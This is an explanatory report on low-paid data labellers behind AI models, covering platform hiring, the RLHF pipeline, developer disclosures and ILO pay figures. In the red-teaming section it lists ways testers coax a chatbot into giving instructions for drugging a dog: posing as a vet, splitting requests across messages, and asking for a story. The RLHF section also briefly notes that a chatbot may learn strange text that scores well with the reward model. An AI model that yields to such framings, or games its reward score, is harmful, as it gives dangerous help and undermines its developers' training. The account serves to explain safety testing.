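# Low-paid data labellers and the training of AI models: what research on crowd work in developing countries shows about pay, dependence and label quality

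## How does a worker's judgement become part of an AI model?

Data labelling means attaching human judgements to text, images, audio or video so that developers can train or test an AI system on the labelled data. A labeller might draw a box around a pedestrian in a street photograph, mark a sentence as hate speech, or say which of two chatbot answers is better. According to *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026), a developer usually formulates a task, draws up a scheme of labels to stand for the truth, and has people apply the scheme to the data.

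*Development of AI*, a brief by researchers at the International Labour Organization (Rani, Gobel and Dhir, 2024), describes a Stanford project that began in 2007 and sent 3.2 million images to about 49,000 workers in 167 countries. The project used the workers' labels to teach a machine to recognise objects. Developers now also use labels to shape how language models behave. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model towards outputs that people rated higher.

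Most clients for online work are in the Global North and most available workers are in the Global South, according to Fairwork (2025), a research project in Oxford and Berlin that rates working conditions on digital platforms. Some of these workers are crowd workers, who take small paid tasks from an open online platform, usually as independent contractors. Others are contracted labellers, who label data for an AI developer through an outsourcing firm or a closed, managed platform. The two groups differ mainly in the intermediary between the worker and the developer. Rani and colleagues surveyed workers on microtask platforms and in outsourcing firms in India and Kenya and found both groups doing similar tasks.

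### Three ways of hiring labellers

Amazon Mechanical Turk was the best-known open platform. Kauffman (2026), who worked there full time, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that Amazon launched it in late 2005 and that at one time more than 500,000 workers had signed up. *Operating an Employer Reputation System* (Silberman and Irani, 2016) explains that clients, whom Amazon called requesters, posted small tasks, and workers chose which ones to do. The client then approved or rejected each submission and paid only for what it approved.

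The client set the price and judged the work. Under Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement*, Amazon had no control over payment for tasks and no duty to settle disputes between workers and clients. A client was supposed to reject work only for "good cause", but in practice the client decided what counted as good cause. If a client did nothing, the system approved the work after a delay that the client had chosen, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Approving and rejecting work*. The client owned the work as soon as the worker had done it, but the worker was paid only after approval.

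Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were independent contractors, so nobody could dismiss them in the ordinary sense, but they had no claim to holiday pay, sick leave or compensation for injury. A client could stop posting tasks. It could also reject work, which lowered the worker's approval rating, the share of past tasks that clients had accepted. Amazon could restrict an account, or the money in it, if it suspected a breach of its rules. Amazon permanently closed the platform, which much of the research on crowd work describes, on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026).

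Managed platforms such as Remotasks and Outlier, which belong to the US company Scale AI, recruit workers, test them and assign them to a client's project, instead of letting clients post tasks to anyone. Workers have some choice of project. Scale AI's *Outlier Updates to Empower Contributors* describes a marketplace where they can pick among projects and take skill screenings to unlock new ones. But they do not negotiate with the client and mostly do not know who it is. Outlier's *Community Guidelines*, which also apply to Remotasks, forbid workers to disclose a customer's identity or discuss projects outside approved channels.

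Here the platform sets the pay. Smart Ecosystem, the company that contracts with the worker, offered a base rate of "up to $31 per hour" in an undated advert for people with a background in sound engineering. The platform also controls the checks. For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, two reporters interviewed more than 50 contractors for Outlier and its competitors. The system told one of them, a teacher in the United States, that there were two faults to correct before an on-screen timer ran out. The teacher found only one and faced going unpaid for the task.

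As on Mechanical Turk, workers must present themselves as independent contractors. The platform can remove them from tasks or disable their accounts, and its terms do not guarantee work. An Outlier worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that they had spent about three days comparing pairs of AI answers, for roughly five hours a day. Outlier then suspended the account for a breach of policy, and the worker received nothing. This is one person's account, and Outlier did not answer the reporters' specific questions, but it shows how much a single company can decide on a managed platform, where it sets rates, judges work and can close accounts.

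An outsourcing firm, or business process outsourcing company (BPO), sells labelling to clients as a service and hires people to do it, typically in its own offices. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for the German development agency GIZ, gives Sama, which operates in Kenya and Uganda, and CloudFactory in Nepal as examples of firms that specialise in AI data. An outsourcing firm pays its workers out of what its clients pay. Large clients have considerable power over contract terms and work standards, so a labeller's wage may depend on a price that the client has already settled. Team leaders and quality auditors check the work, helped by software that records speed and errors.

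Although the workers have an office and a supervisor, Rani and colleagues found that only a very small proportion were salaried employees with formal contracts. The rest had temporary contracts or were paid by the day, hour or task. The firm can let a temporary contract lapse, and a client can end the work by moving its project. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two of its co-authors, Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi and Sonia Kgomo, who moderated Facebook content through Sama. Both lost their jobs when the project moved to another firm, Majorel, shortly before their contracts were due to expire. They regard this as part of a pattern of retaliation for their advocacy.

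These arrangements overlap. Pidoux and colleagues list Sigma AI and Toloka AI among the outsourcing firms, but the two companies have no offices in Africa and reach workers there entirely online.

### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose that a developer wants its chatbot to refuse help with cruelty to animals. The following case is invented, but the steps are standard.

A user writes that a neighbour's dog barks all night and asks what to put in its food to keep it quiet. The model produces two answers, which a labeller sees side by side on a screen. Answer A declines to suggest a drug, explains that a sedative could kill the dog, and proposes talking to the neighbour or making a noise complaint. Answer B names a common sleeping tablet and a dose.

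The labeller has already read a written guideline, which might put avoiding harm first and rank answers by helpfulness only where neither does harm. Small groups of researchers and AI practitioners write most such instructions, as Gao and colleagues note, and people in the process usually accept them as correct. The choice therefore depends partly on the labeller's own opinion of the dog, the neighbour or the question, and partly on how the labeller applies someone else's rule to a case that its writers may not have foreseen. The labeller picks A. That choice is a preference label, a worker's judgement of which of two or more model outputs is better.

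The platform or firm then checks the labels. It may slip in gold questions, which are tasks with a known answer, and drop the work of people who miss too many. It may give the same pair to a second labeller and calculate the agreement rate, which is how often the two give the same answer. Or it may have a reviewer look at the choice again. For comparisons like this one, all these checks rely on other people's judgement, which can also be wrong. Somebody decided the gold answer beforehand, and two labellers can agree on a mistake. Gao and colleagues also cite research in which disagreement often reflected nuances that the task's designers had missed, especially where a judgement depended on social or cultural context. Throwing out the minority answer may remove that information.

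The labels that pass go into the training of a reward model, which learns to predict which output people would prefer. It is usually a language model that engineers have altered so that it gives each answer a single number, or score, instead of writing text. The standard formula linking the scores to people's choices is known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

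P is the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B. The scores that the reward model gives to the two answers, each read together with the prompt, are r_A and r_B. The term exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. P depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both would not change it. If the scores are equal, P is one half, and it approaches 1 as the gap grows in favour of A.

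Before training on the two answers about the dog, the reward model might give A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.7. The gap is -0.5, so the formula gives a probability of 1/(1+exp(0.5)), or about 0.38, that a person would choose A. The labeller did choose A, so training adjusts the reward model's internal numbers to make that choice more probable. After many such adjustments, A might score 1.4 and B -0.6. The gap is then 2, and the probability is 1/(1+exp(-2)), or about 0.88.

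Engineers measure the error on each comparison as the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. In this example, the error falls from 0.97 to 0.13. If the labeller had clicked on B by mistake, the same procedure would have pushed the scores in the opposite direction.

One comparison seldom has much effect, because the reward model is fitted to a large number of them at once. Where labellers disagree, the fitted gap between the two scores is smaller. If seven in ten people chose A in comparisons like this one, the best-fitting gap would be the natural logarithm of 7/3, or about 0.85. The formula doesn't account for why labellers disagree, so three careless workers would have the same effect on the score as three thoughtful dissenters.

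In the last stage, the chatbot writes answers to many new prompts, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier version of the model, since the chatbot may otherwise learn to write strange text that scores well but reads badly. No labeller needs to see the new answers, because the reward model applies the patterns it learned from workers' comparisons to new prompts. The choice about the dog can therefore influence the reply to a question about a cat or a child. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, using a version of the same formula.

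### Other labels that make a model safer

A safety-relevant label is any label that developers use to make a model refuse, filter or avoid harmful output, or to test whether it does. Preference labels are one kind, but they are limited because they only compare answers. If both answers about the dog had named a drug, the labeller would still have had to choose one, unless the task allowed them to mark both as bad.

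To label harmful content, a worker assigns each item to a category. They might mark a user's question as a request for help in hurting an animal, or a passage as sexual, violent or harmless. Developers use these labels to train a filter, a separate program that blocks text or removes it from training data. Sama's workers in Kenya classified disturbing material for ChatGPT, according to a *Time* investigation cited by Pidoux and colleagues. Social media moderation can also supply training data, because a company can train automatic detection on decisions to remove or keep posts. Items near the boundary between harmful and harmless are hard to judge. For example, a question about how much sedative a vet would give a dog is harmless, but its wording is close to that of a request for help in hurting one.

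Workers also write example answers. In the case of the dog's neighbour, the worker writes the reply the chatbot should have given, rather than choosing between two, and developers train the model to imitate it. This is more demanding than clicking on a reply. The worker's wording, tone and facts all enter the training data, so if a worker writes a refusal that lectures the user, the model learns to do the same.

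In adversarial testing, or red teaming, the worker tries to make the model fail. A tester seeking instructions for drugging a dog might claim to be a vet, spread the request over several messages, or ask for a story in which a character does it. Developers can use the record of prompts that produced harmful output to measure how safe a model is or to create new training examples. Quality is harder to define than for the other labels, because a tester who finds no failure may have tested badly or may have been testing a robust model.

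One worker may do several of these jobs. Nearly all the people AlgorithmWatch interviewed worked on language models, for instance writing prompts or evaluating answers to prompts that others had written. Other tasks included identifying violent content and factual errors.

### Why most research covers open platforms

Researchers could hire workers directly on open platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, which expressly allowed requesters to use the site for research. A social scientist could post a questionnaire as a paid task and get answers from workers without asking an employer for access. A computer scientist could post the same labelling task at two rates of pay, include gold questions, whose answers were already known, and compare the accuracy of the two groups. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), for example, surveyed Mechanical Turk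 workers about fair payment, privacy and data quality, and found that their preferences often conflicted with what language-processing researchers commonly believed.

Fairwork also recruited workers through the platforms themselves for its 2025 ratings of 16 platforms. It found every respondent this way on 11 of them. For most of the others, it had to use social media groups, workers' forums or some help from the company. The survey reached 776 workers in 100 countries, but Fairwork did not set out to build a representative sample. Recruiting through a platform also introduces bias because it misses people who have left or lost their accounts.

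Contracted labellers are harder to reach because an outsider cannot post a questionnaire to an outsourcing firm's staff, and a manager who grants access may influence who answers. Workers may also have signed confidentiality agreements. Outlier forbids its workers to share task instructions or screenshots, or to keep records of project material outside its systems. A study of label quality would need that material. In the questionnaire by Pidoux and colleagues, 42 of the 63 people who answered a question about problems at work named strict confidentiality agreements, and 52 named fear of reprisal for speaking up.

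So the imbalance in the research reflects what researchers could get access to more than what is important. Experiments on pay and accuracy were mostly run where the experimenter could set the pay. Evidence on contracted work comes more often from interviews, leaked documents, court cases and unions. These sources can reveal a good deal about working conditions, but they seldom allow anyone to measure the quality of the labels.

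### Mapping contracted work in Africa

The map by Pidoux and colleagues is an attempt to get round this problem with workers' help. It came out of a seven-month project, from August 2024 to March 2025, between the African Content Moderators Union and PersonalData.IO, a data rights NGO. Union members and researchers met online every week. Each participant provided information about companies from personal knowledge and experience, and the group combined this with information from the companies' websites. A data scientist put the entries into a common format and plotted them, and the group then reviewed the map.

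Inside knowledge was essential because firms change their names and often describe themselves only as call centres. A person contracted as a "customer service representative" may spend the day labelling data, moderating content and answering customers.

The group identified 17 major firms. Six have their headquarters in Africa, five in North America, four in Europe, one in the Middle East and one in South-East Asia. Ten of the 17 operate in Africa, together covering 43 of the continent's 55 countries, and half of those ten are themselves based in Kenya, Mauritius or South Africa. The researchers found client information for only seven firms. These seven mainly serve North American and European clients, though some also serve African banks, telephone companies and shops.

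The map shows where firms in this business operate, but not how many people label data in each country, and the researchers knew of no official statistics on that number. The map also reflects what union members in East and West Africa happened to know, so it may omit firms elsewhere on the continent.

The questionnaire that accompanied the map covered a much narrower group. Of its 81 respondents, 78 were content moderators, and only 21 had done data labelling. Of the 66 who gave a location, 62 were in Kenya.

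## Who makes the safety-relevant labels, and how many of them are low-paid?

No one appears to have published a figure for the share of safety-relevant labels that low-paid workers make. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic described the people who labelled data for their early RLHF models, but developers have since disclosed much less about who labels their data.

The workers in the early descriptions only partly overlap with those studied in research on crowd work in developing countries. Anthropic used Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, but only those in the United States. OpenAI's labellers included many nationals of developing countries, but OpenAI tested them before hiring them through a freelance website and a data company.

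### OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early language model, with RLHF to follow users' instructions. About 40 contractors labelled the data, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022). OpenAI found them through Upwork, a freelancing website, or through Scale AI.

OpenAI wanted labellers who would recognise sensitive material, so it tested candidates in four ways. Its researchers marked a set of prompts and answers for sensitive content, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. They did the same with rankings of model answers. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, and the researchers scored these replies from 1 to 7. Candidates then named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive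 speech. OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement and a writing score of 6, although the final choice was subjective.

Only 19 labellers answered a voluntary, anonymous survey about themselves. 22% (about four people) were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe each accounted for 5%. The survey recorded nationality rather than residence, so it does not show how many labellers lived in low-wage countries. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a review of developers' published documents, reports that 53% were based in South-East Asia, but this figure comes from the labeller survey's question on ethnicity.

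Nearly nine in ten respondents had a degree, and on the whole they thought their pay was fair. They may still have been low-paid, because people may judge fairness against local wages.

The labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. They also flagged answers that contained sexual or violent content, gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected group. But OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

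### Anthropic's crowd workers

Anthropic's early data came from the kind of open platform that crowd-work researchers usually studied. Bai and colleagues invited Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who held the platform's "master" qualification to produce data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They also hired people on Upwork, but Mechanical Turk workers produced about 80% of the data.

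The workers talked with a model and compared two possible answers at each turn. In one set of conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful answer. In the other they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful answer. The second set produced about 44,000 of the roughly 162,000 comparisons. These 44,000 are safety-relevant labels in the strict sense, and crowd workers in a rich country made them.

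Bai and colleagues screened workers by spot-checking their writing, guessing that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge answers well. They did not filter workers by how often they agreed with the researchers or with each other. They concentrated on the roughly 20 workers who had produced about 80% of the data, listed those they wanted to keep, and stayed in touch with them by email and Slack. Although these people were formally crowd workers, they had a closer relationship with the client than most workers on the platform would have had.

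The researchers had also tried workers from other countries and found the quality of their work "considerably lower". They relied on spot checks, not a systematic study, so the finding is better evidence of why Anthropic hired in the United States than of how well people elsewhere do the work.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic asked their labellers for different things. OpenAI selected people who agreed with its researchers, which suggests that it wanted them to extend the researchers' judgement to more cases. Anthropic largely let workers decide for themselves what was helpful or harmful, and treated their choices as evidence. If this reading is right, a worker's country and background probably influenced the labels more in Anthropic's project than in OpenAI's, where the selection tests would have removed some of the variation.

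Anthropic hired in the same way for adversarial testing. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes 324 crowd workers in the United States, 307 from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork. Mechanical Turk workers received between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, and Upwork workers received $20 an hour.

Two other projects also used labellers in the United States. According to *LaMDA* (2022), Google used a pool of American crowd workers to label the safety of its conversation model's answers, and about three-quarters of the pool had a degree. In *STAR* (2024), a study of adversarial testing, participants spent 1,614 hours attacking models and 1,622 hours labelling the results. All of them lived in the United States, for what the researchers called logistical reasons, and earned at least the local living wage.

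So the published adversarial data came mostly from Americans. This may partly reflect which projects their developers chose to describe in detail.

### What developers have disclosed since

Chalkidis looked for information on how labellers were hired, selected and trained in documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, covering models up to GPT-5 and Claude 4 in 2025. The early papers contained most of this information. Later documents focused on test results and new capabilities.

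A second source, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores AI developers on what they disclose. It has 12 questions about how a company acquired its training data, including one on the pay, location and legal protection of people who produce data. The table combines the statements that Chalkidis found with each company's score on these 12 questions.

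| Developer | Statements about labellers after the early papers | Data-acquisition score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nothing further for GPT-4 or later models | 8% |
| Anthropic | Several unnamed "data work platforms" hire and manage workers (Claude 3 and 4) | 25% |
| Google | Some projects considered gender presentation, age and ethnicity (Gemini 1) | 33% |
| Meta | Tests of reading, writing and understanding of guidelines (Llama 2); unnamed vendors (Llama 4) | 33% |
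| Alibaba | Annotators ranked answers (Qwen 2); nothing on hiring | 17% |
| DeepSeek | Not in Chalkidis's survey | 17% |

The scores cover all types of data, including web pages and licensed books, so a company can score 33% without answering a third of the questions about labour. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI zero for labour practices, with the entry "Not disclosed". OpenAI had agreed to submit a report for the index, so the assessors did not simply overlook a document.

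Anthropic's statement describes the work in the most detail. Labellers choose preferred outputs, evaluate outputs against a range of criteria and test models adversarially for safety weaknesses. All three tasks can produce safety-relevant labels. Information available in 2022 showed that Anthropic's labellers lived in the United States, but the passage that Chalkidis quotes from the later statement does not identify a supplier, country or rate of pay.

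Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023, many times more than OpenAI or Anthropic had described a year earlier, but did not give the number of labellers or their countries. Google stated that its data collection followed best practices based on guidance from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, but this statement does not identify who did the work.

Companies can be open about labour. IBM received every available point for the resources that went into its model, including the point for labour practices. Wan and colleagues conclude that the differences between companies reflect their choices as well as shared pressures such as copyright lawsuits and competition.

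The average score on the whole index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The assessors had made several questions stricter, so the fall overstates any change in companies' behaviour. Only 30% of the companies the assessors contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the same decline in transparency.

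The index assessed models that were current in May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3. Companies have since replaced these models, so the 2025 scores don't show whether they have disclosed more about the labour behind the new ones.

Most of the information about suppliers comes from journalists. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports that Sama has held contracts with Meta and OpenAI. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the companies that find specialists for developers such as OpenAI and Meta. Neither article reports how much work each supplier does, so we cannot tell from them whether most labels come from Kenya or the United States.

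A gap in disclosure does not prove that a developer relies on low-paid labour. Similarly, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a study of research papers on language processing, found that researchers often leave out the pay, training and demographics of their labellers, but it does not treat an unreported practice as one that didn't happen.

### The shift towards specialists

Developers now advertise for labellers with professional knowledge. Bianet describes programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists who train models, sometimes for $150 an hour or more. An engineer can spot an error in a bridge calculation that an ordinary labeller would miss, and as models improve, more of their errors may take an expert to spot.

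Job adverts give some idea of the scale of recruitment. For the Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025), reporters collected adverts from Mindrift, a managed platform owned by the data company Toloka. Between mid-March and mid-July 2025, Mindrift posted more than 5,770 adverts in 62 countries. The United States accounted for 10% of them, and South Africa had the third-highest number. Outlier had more than 42,000 adverts on LinkedIn on one day in May.

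These numbers do not measure the amount of specialist work. Mindrift's adverts had only 238 different titles, and the company reposted the same roles in many places. It did not promise work to the people it recruited, and some waited weeks or months for a task. Mindrift said it needed a large pool because contributors usually work only a few hours a week. Antonio Casilli, a professor who has studied data work for over ten years, suspected that the adverts were also meant to impress investors.

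Casilli doubts that the workforce has really changed. In his research he had already met people with master's degrees and doctorates labelling data for simple image-recognition systems. The early disclosures partly support him. Most InstructGPT respondents had degrees, and so did the contractors for an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web. *WebGPT* (2021) reports that these contractors were "generally highly educated" and that OpenAI paid them by the hour.

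However, labellers with degrees are not necessarily hired for their specialist knowledge. A physics graduate uses that knowledge when checking a physics answer, but not when drawing boxes around cars. Casilli's observation shows that educated labellers are not new. Specialist work may still be growing, and the rates that Bianet reports suggest that some developers are willing to pay for it.

Specialists are not necessarily well paid either. Mindrift adjusts its rates for expertise, language skills and the cost of living in each region, so an editor in Cape Town might earn much less than an editor in Boston for the same task. Joan Kinyua, president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told the reporters that a labeller with a PhD gets the same pay as everyone else.

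The less specialised jobs have not disappeared. In June 2025, Toloka Annotators, a sister platform of Mindrift, advertised for data annotators in South Africa and several Indian cities. The evidence is consistent with specialists joining an existing workforce rather than replacing it.

### The shift towards feedback from AI models

Developers also use AI models for work that labellers used to do. In the case of the neighbour's dog, a developer could write a rule that answers should not help anyone harm an animal, and ask a language model which of the two answers follows it better. The developer can then use the model's choice in training like a preference label. Alternatively, the developer can have a model write a new answer that follows the rule, and pair it with one that a model wrote without the rule.

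Anthropic calls its version of this method Constitutional AI, after the written list of principles that the model applies. In its documents on Claude 2, Anthropic presented the list's explicit values as an alternative to values that a model picks up implicitly from human feedback. People still make moral choices under this method, but they make many of them when writing the rules, and the rule writers are more likely to be a developer's own staff than low-paid labellers.

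The size of this shift is uncertain. Meta stated in 2024 that most of the training data for Llama 3 was model-generated, and Chalkidis infers the same about Qwen 2.5 from Alibaba's documents. Both claims are about training data in general, which includes mathematics and computer code as well as safety. OpenAI added model-generated comparisons to the data for GPT-4's reward model, but the example it gave concerned factual errors. In their recent documents, OpenAI and Anthropic do not explain how they use human labels, or whether they still train models on them.

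People can do more labelling even as their share of it falls. For example, a developer might once have bought 100,000 human comparisons and used no others. If it now buys one million and generates nine million with a model, the human share has fallen to 10%, but people are doing ten times as much labelling. These numbers are invented, but the total number of comparisons did grow in the early years. Chalkidis puts the first preference datasets at between 50,000 and 200,000 comparisons and later ones in the millions.

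### Safety work that low-paid workers still do

The evidence is strongest for labels on harmful content. Sama's work for OpenAI in Kenya is the best-known case, and accounts of similar work have followed. Michael Geoffrey Asia, now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, told Koebler that he had spent eight hours a day describing each frame of pornographic videos for a labelling company. Koebler reports that Kenyan labellers often earn just a few dollars a day. Such labels could train a system either to filter sexual material or to generate it, so a task that involves harmful content is not necessarily safety work.

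Marivate (2026), in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, cites 2024 research that found heavy reliance on underpaid African workers for RLHF and for filtering out toxic text. This supports the view that low-paid Africans have worked on safety, but Marivate gives no figure for their share of either task.

By contrast, the groups of adversarial prompt writers that Anthropic and *STAR* described were American. Anthropic has since listed adversarial testing among the tasks of its data work platforms, which may recruit in other countries. Testers in poorer countries may well do this work, but the developers' statements don't establish that they do.

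Ratings in languages other than English are more likely to involve people in developing countries, because many speakers of those languages live there. Such ratings were a small part of the early work, and at least 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English. Anthropic later reported adding some non-English feedback for Claude 2 but did not say how much or who provided it.

A rater checking an answer in Hausa or Quechua may need to recognise an insult, a local rumour or dangerous advice that a literal translation would not reveal. Marivate argues that people with this knowledge are very scarce for many languages, and finds that their work is often unpaid, even though scarcity would normally raise pay. A major benchmark covers 64 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages, so most of them may have little safety rating at all.

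The least is known about checks on labels written by AI models. A developer might ask a specialist to review difficult cases, or a low-paid worker to confirm thousands of routine ones. The statements that Chalkidis quotes include no details of who does this checking or how often. The checks matter because one badly worded rule can produce the same mistake in thousands of labels, and a person checking a sample may be the only one able to notice it.

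### Three groups that reports often merge

For questions about AI safety, it helps to separate data labellers into low-paid people who label text for language models, low-paid people who label images and video, and well-paid specialists. Press coverage tends to describe them all as a single workforce.

Low-paid text labellers matter most here because their judgements can affect what a model refuses to do. Some of the InstructGPT contractors may have been low-paid, but the survey of 19 of them does not report wages or countries of residence.

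Image and video labellers usually mark where objects are. Kinyua, who has worked for more than 20 labelling companies, described a move from boxes to cuboids, which mark an object's depth as well as its height and width. These labels can matter for the safety of a driverless car, but a chatbot can't learn from them which answers people prefer. Research on the pay of people who label street scenes is therefore relevant to the labour market in Nairobi, but it is little help in judging the accuracy of preference labels. The people who do these two kinds of labelling do overlap, since one firm may sell both services and one worker may move between them.

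Well-paid specialists may write difficult questions or correct answers in law, medicine or programming. Some of this work is safety-relevant, for instance when a doctor judges whether medical advice is dangerous. But a lawyer who improves the contracts a model drafts is mostly making the model more useful, so high spending on specialists would not show that they make most of the safety labels.

Even a full count of low-paid and better-paid workers would not show what share of the labels low-paid workers made, because some workers produce far more than others. For WebGPT, 5 of the 56 contractors supplied about half of the data. If those five had been low-paid and the rest well-paid, low-paid people would have made up 9% of the workforce but produced about half of the labels. Calculating the share would require developers to publish the number of labels for each task, along with the country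 and effective hourly pay of the people who made them.

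## What do crowd workers in developing countries earn?

Crowd workers in developing countries earned an average of about $2.10 an hour in 2017, roughly half as much as those in rich countries. The figure comes from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, and includes time spent looking for tasks. The typical worker earned less, because a few high earners raised the average. Some economists nevertheless think this is good pay by local standards.

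### Counting the unpaid time

Someone who finishes a 50-cent task in six minutes seems to earn $5 an hour. If it took another six minutes to find the task, the rate is $2.50, and if the client rejects the work it is nothing. Effective hourly pay takes account of this. It is earnings divided by all hours worked, including unpaid search, tests, waiting and rejected work:

effective hourly pay = E / (H_paid + H_unpaid)

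E is the money the worker received. It should exclude transfer fees, which can take a noticeable share of small payments to developing countries. Dividing the top and bottom by the paid hours gives a version that is easier to use with survey results:

effective hourly pay = w / (1 + u)

Here w is pay per paid hour, and u is the number of unpaid hours for each paid one.

The ILO's 2017 survey provides a check. *Digital labour platforms and the future of work* (Berg, Furrer and colleagues, 2018) reports average pay of $4.43 per paid hour. The World Economic Forum's summary of the survey, *Digital Labour Platforms Impact Working Conditions. Here's How*, puts unpaid work at 20 minutes "every hour". If that means 20 minutes on top of each paid hour, u is one third, and average pay including unpaid time is $4.43 divided by 4/3, or about $3.32. Berg and colleagues calculated $3.31 from the workers'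 answers. Counting the 20 minutes as part of each hour would give $2.95, so they must be on top of each paid hour.

Unpaid work therefore cut average pay by a quarter. This work included looking for tasks, earning qualifications, checking clients' reputations on forums, and doing work that clients rejected. In a separate survey by the German trade union IG Metall, most workers on Prolific, a platform for research questionnaires, reported spending just over an hour looking for work for every hour they worked. Counting that search time, the $6.50 an hour that Prolific asked researchers to pay falls to less than $3.25.

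### The ILO's global surveys

In 2015 and 2017, the ILO surveyed 3,500 workers from 75 countries on five platforms. It asked them what they earned from crowd work in a typical week and how many paid and unpaid hours they worked. The 2017 pay figures come from about 2,000 people, excluding the highest and lowest 1% on each platform.

| Workers surveyed in 2017 | Mean per paid hour | Mean with unpaid time | Median with unpaid time |
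|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, United States | $8.51 | $6.54 | $5.63 |
| Mechanical Turk, India | $3.40 | $2.53 | $1.67 |
| Prolific | $5.45 | $4.26 | $3.56 |
| Clickworker | $4.49 | $3.19 | $2.13 |
| Microworkers | $3.00 | $2.15 | $1.01 |
| CrowdFlower | $2.65 | $1.95 | $1.11 |
| All | $4.43 | $3.31 | $2.16 |

Half the workers earned less than the median. On Microworkers, that means half of them earned about a dollar an hour or less.

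Average pay, counting unpaid time, was $4.70 in Northern America, $3.00 in Europe and Central Asia, $2.22 in Asia and the Pacific, and $1.33 in Africa. Part of the difference comes from the platforms people used. About 86% of Prolific's workers were in the United States or the United Kingdom, and Prolific paid more than most platforms.

The ILO's *World Employment and Social Outlook 2021* found that average effective pay on microtask platforms, which offer the small tasks that crowd workers do, was $2.10 an hour in developing countries and $4.00 in developed ones. Its higher figure of $2.80 for developing countries covers freelance platforms as well as microtasks. That figure includes unpaid time, and the corresponding figure per paid hour is $4.10. The median for this mixed group was $1.40.

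The ILO estimates that freelancers in developing countries earn 60% less than those in developed countries, after adjusting for workers' basic characteristics and the type of task. This estimate covers platforms such as Upwork, where clients hire people for longer jobs like translation or programming. Before the adjustments, freelancers averaged $5.50 in developing countries and $12.60 in developed ones, a gap of 56%. The unadjusted gap for microtasks was smaller, at about 48%. The 60% figure is therefore a poor guide to what crowd workers earn for labelling images, but it is more relevant to the labellers OpenAI found through Upwork.

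On Mechanical Turk in 2017, American workers averaged about 2.5 times as much per hour as Indian workers. When Berg and colleagues adjusted for the workers' characteristics and the kinds of task they did, the ratio rose to 4.6, partly because the Indian workers were more educated and experienced. Clients could restrict tasks to particular countries, and they often kept better-paid work such as writing and editing for Americans.

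Some workers got round such restrictions by hiding their location. The ILO interviewed a woman with a degree in economics and statistics who told a platform she lived in Connecticut. This gave her access to academic writing jobs, which paid her about $490 a month on average.

### Logged work instead of memory

Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, used a browser plugin to record when workers accepted and submitted each task, because few people know exactly how long they spend looking for tasks. The plugin logged 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers between September 2014 and January 2017.

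The simplest way to calculate pay from such a log is to divide the reward by the time between accepting a task and submitting it. But workers often accepted several tasks at once to stop others from taking them, so this method counts some minutes more than once and makes pay look too low. It also ignores time between tasks, which makes pay look too high. The researchers therefore tried two other methods. One merged overlapping tasks into a single stretch of work, and the other also joined tasks less than a minute apart.

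Depending on the method, the median worker earned between $1.77 and $2.11 an hour, and the mean was between $3.13 and $3.48. Only about 4% earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. The average client paid over $11 an hour, but low-paying clients posted most of the available tasks.

About 75% of Mechanical Turk's workers in 2017 were in the United States and 18% in India, according to platform statistics cited by Berg and colleagues. The log is therefore more useful here as a check on the ILO's method than as evidence of pay in developing countries. If three-quarters of the workers were American and the rest earned as much as the Indians, the ILO's averages imply about $4.90 an hour for the whole platform in 2015 and $5.50 in 2017. The logged averages are at least 29% lower.

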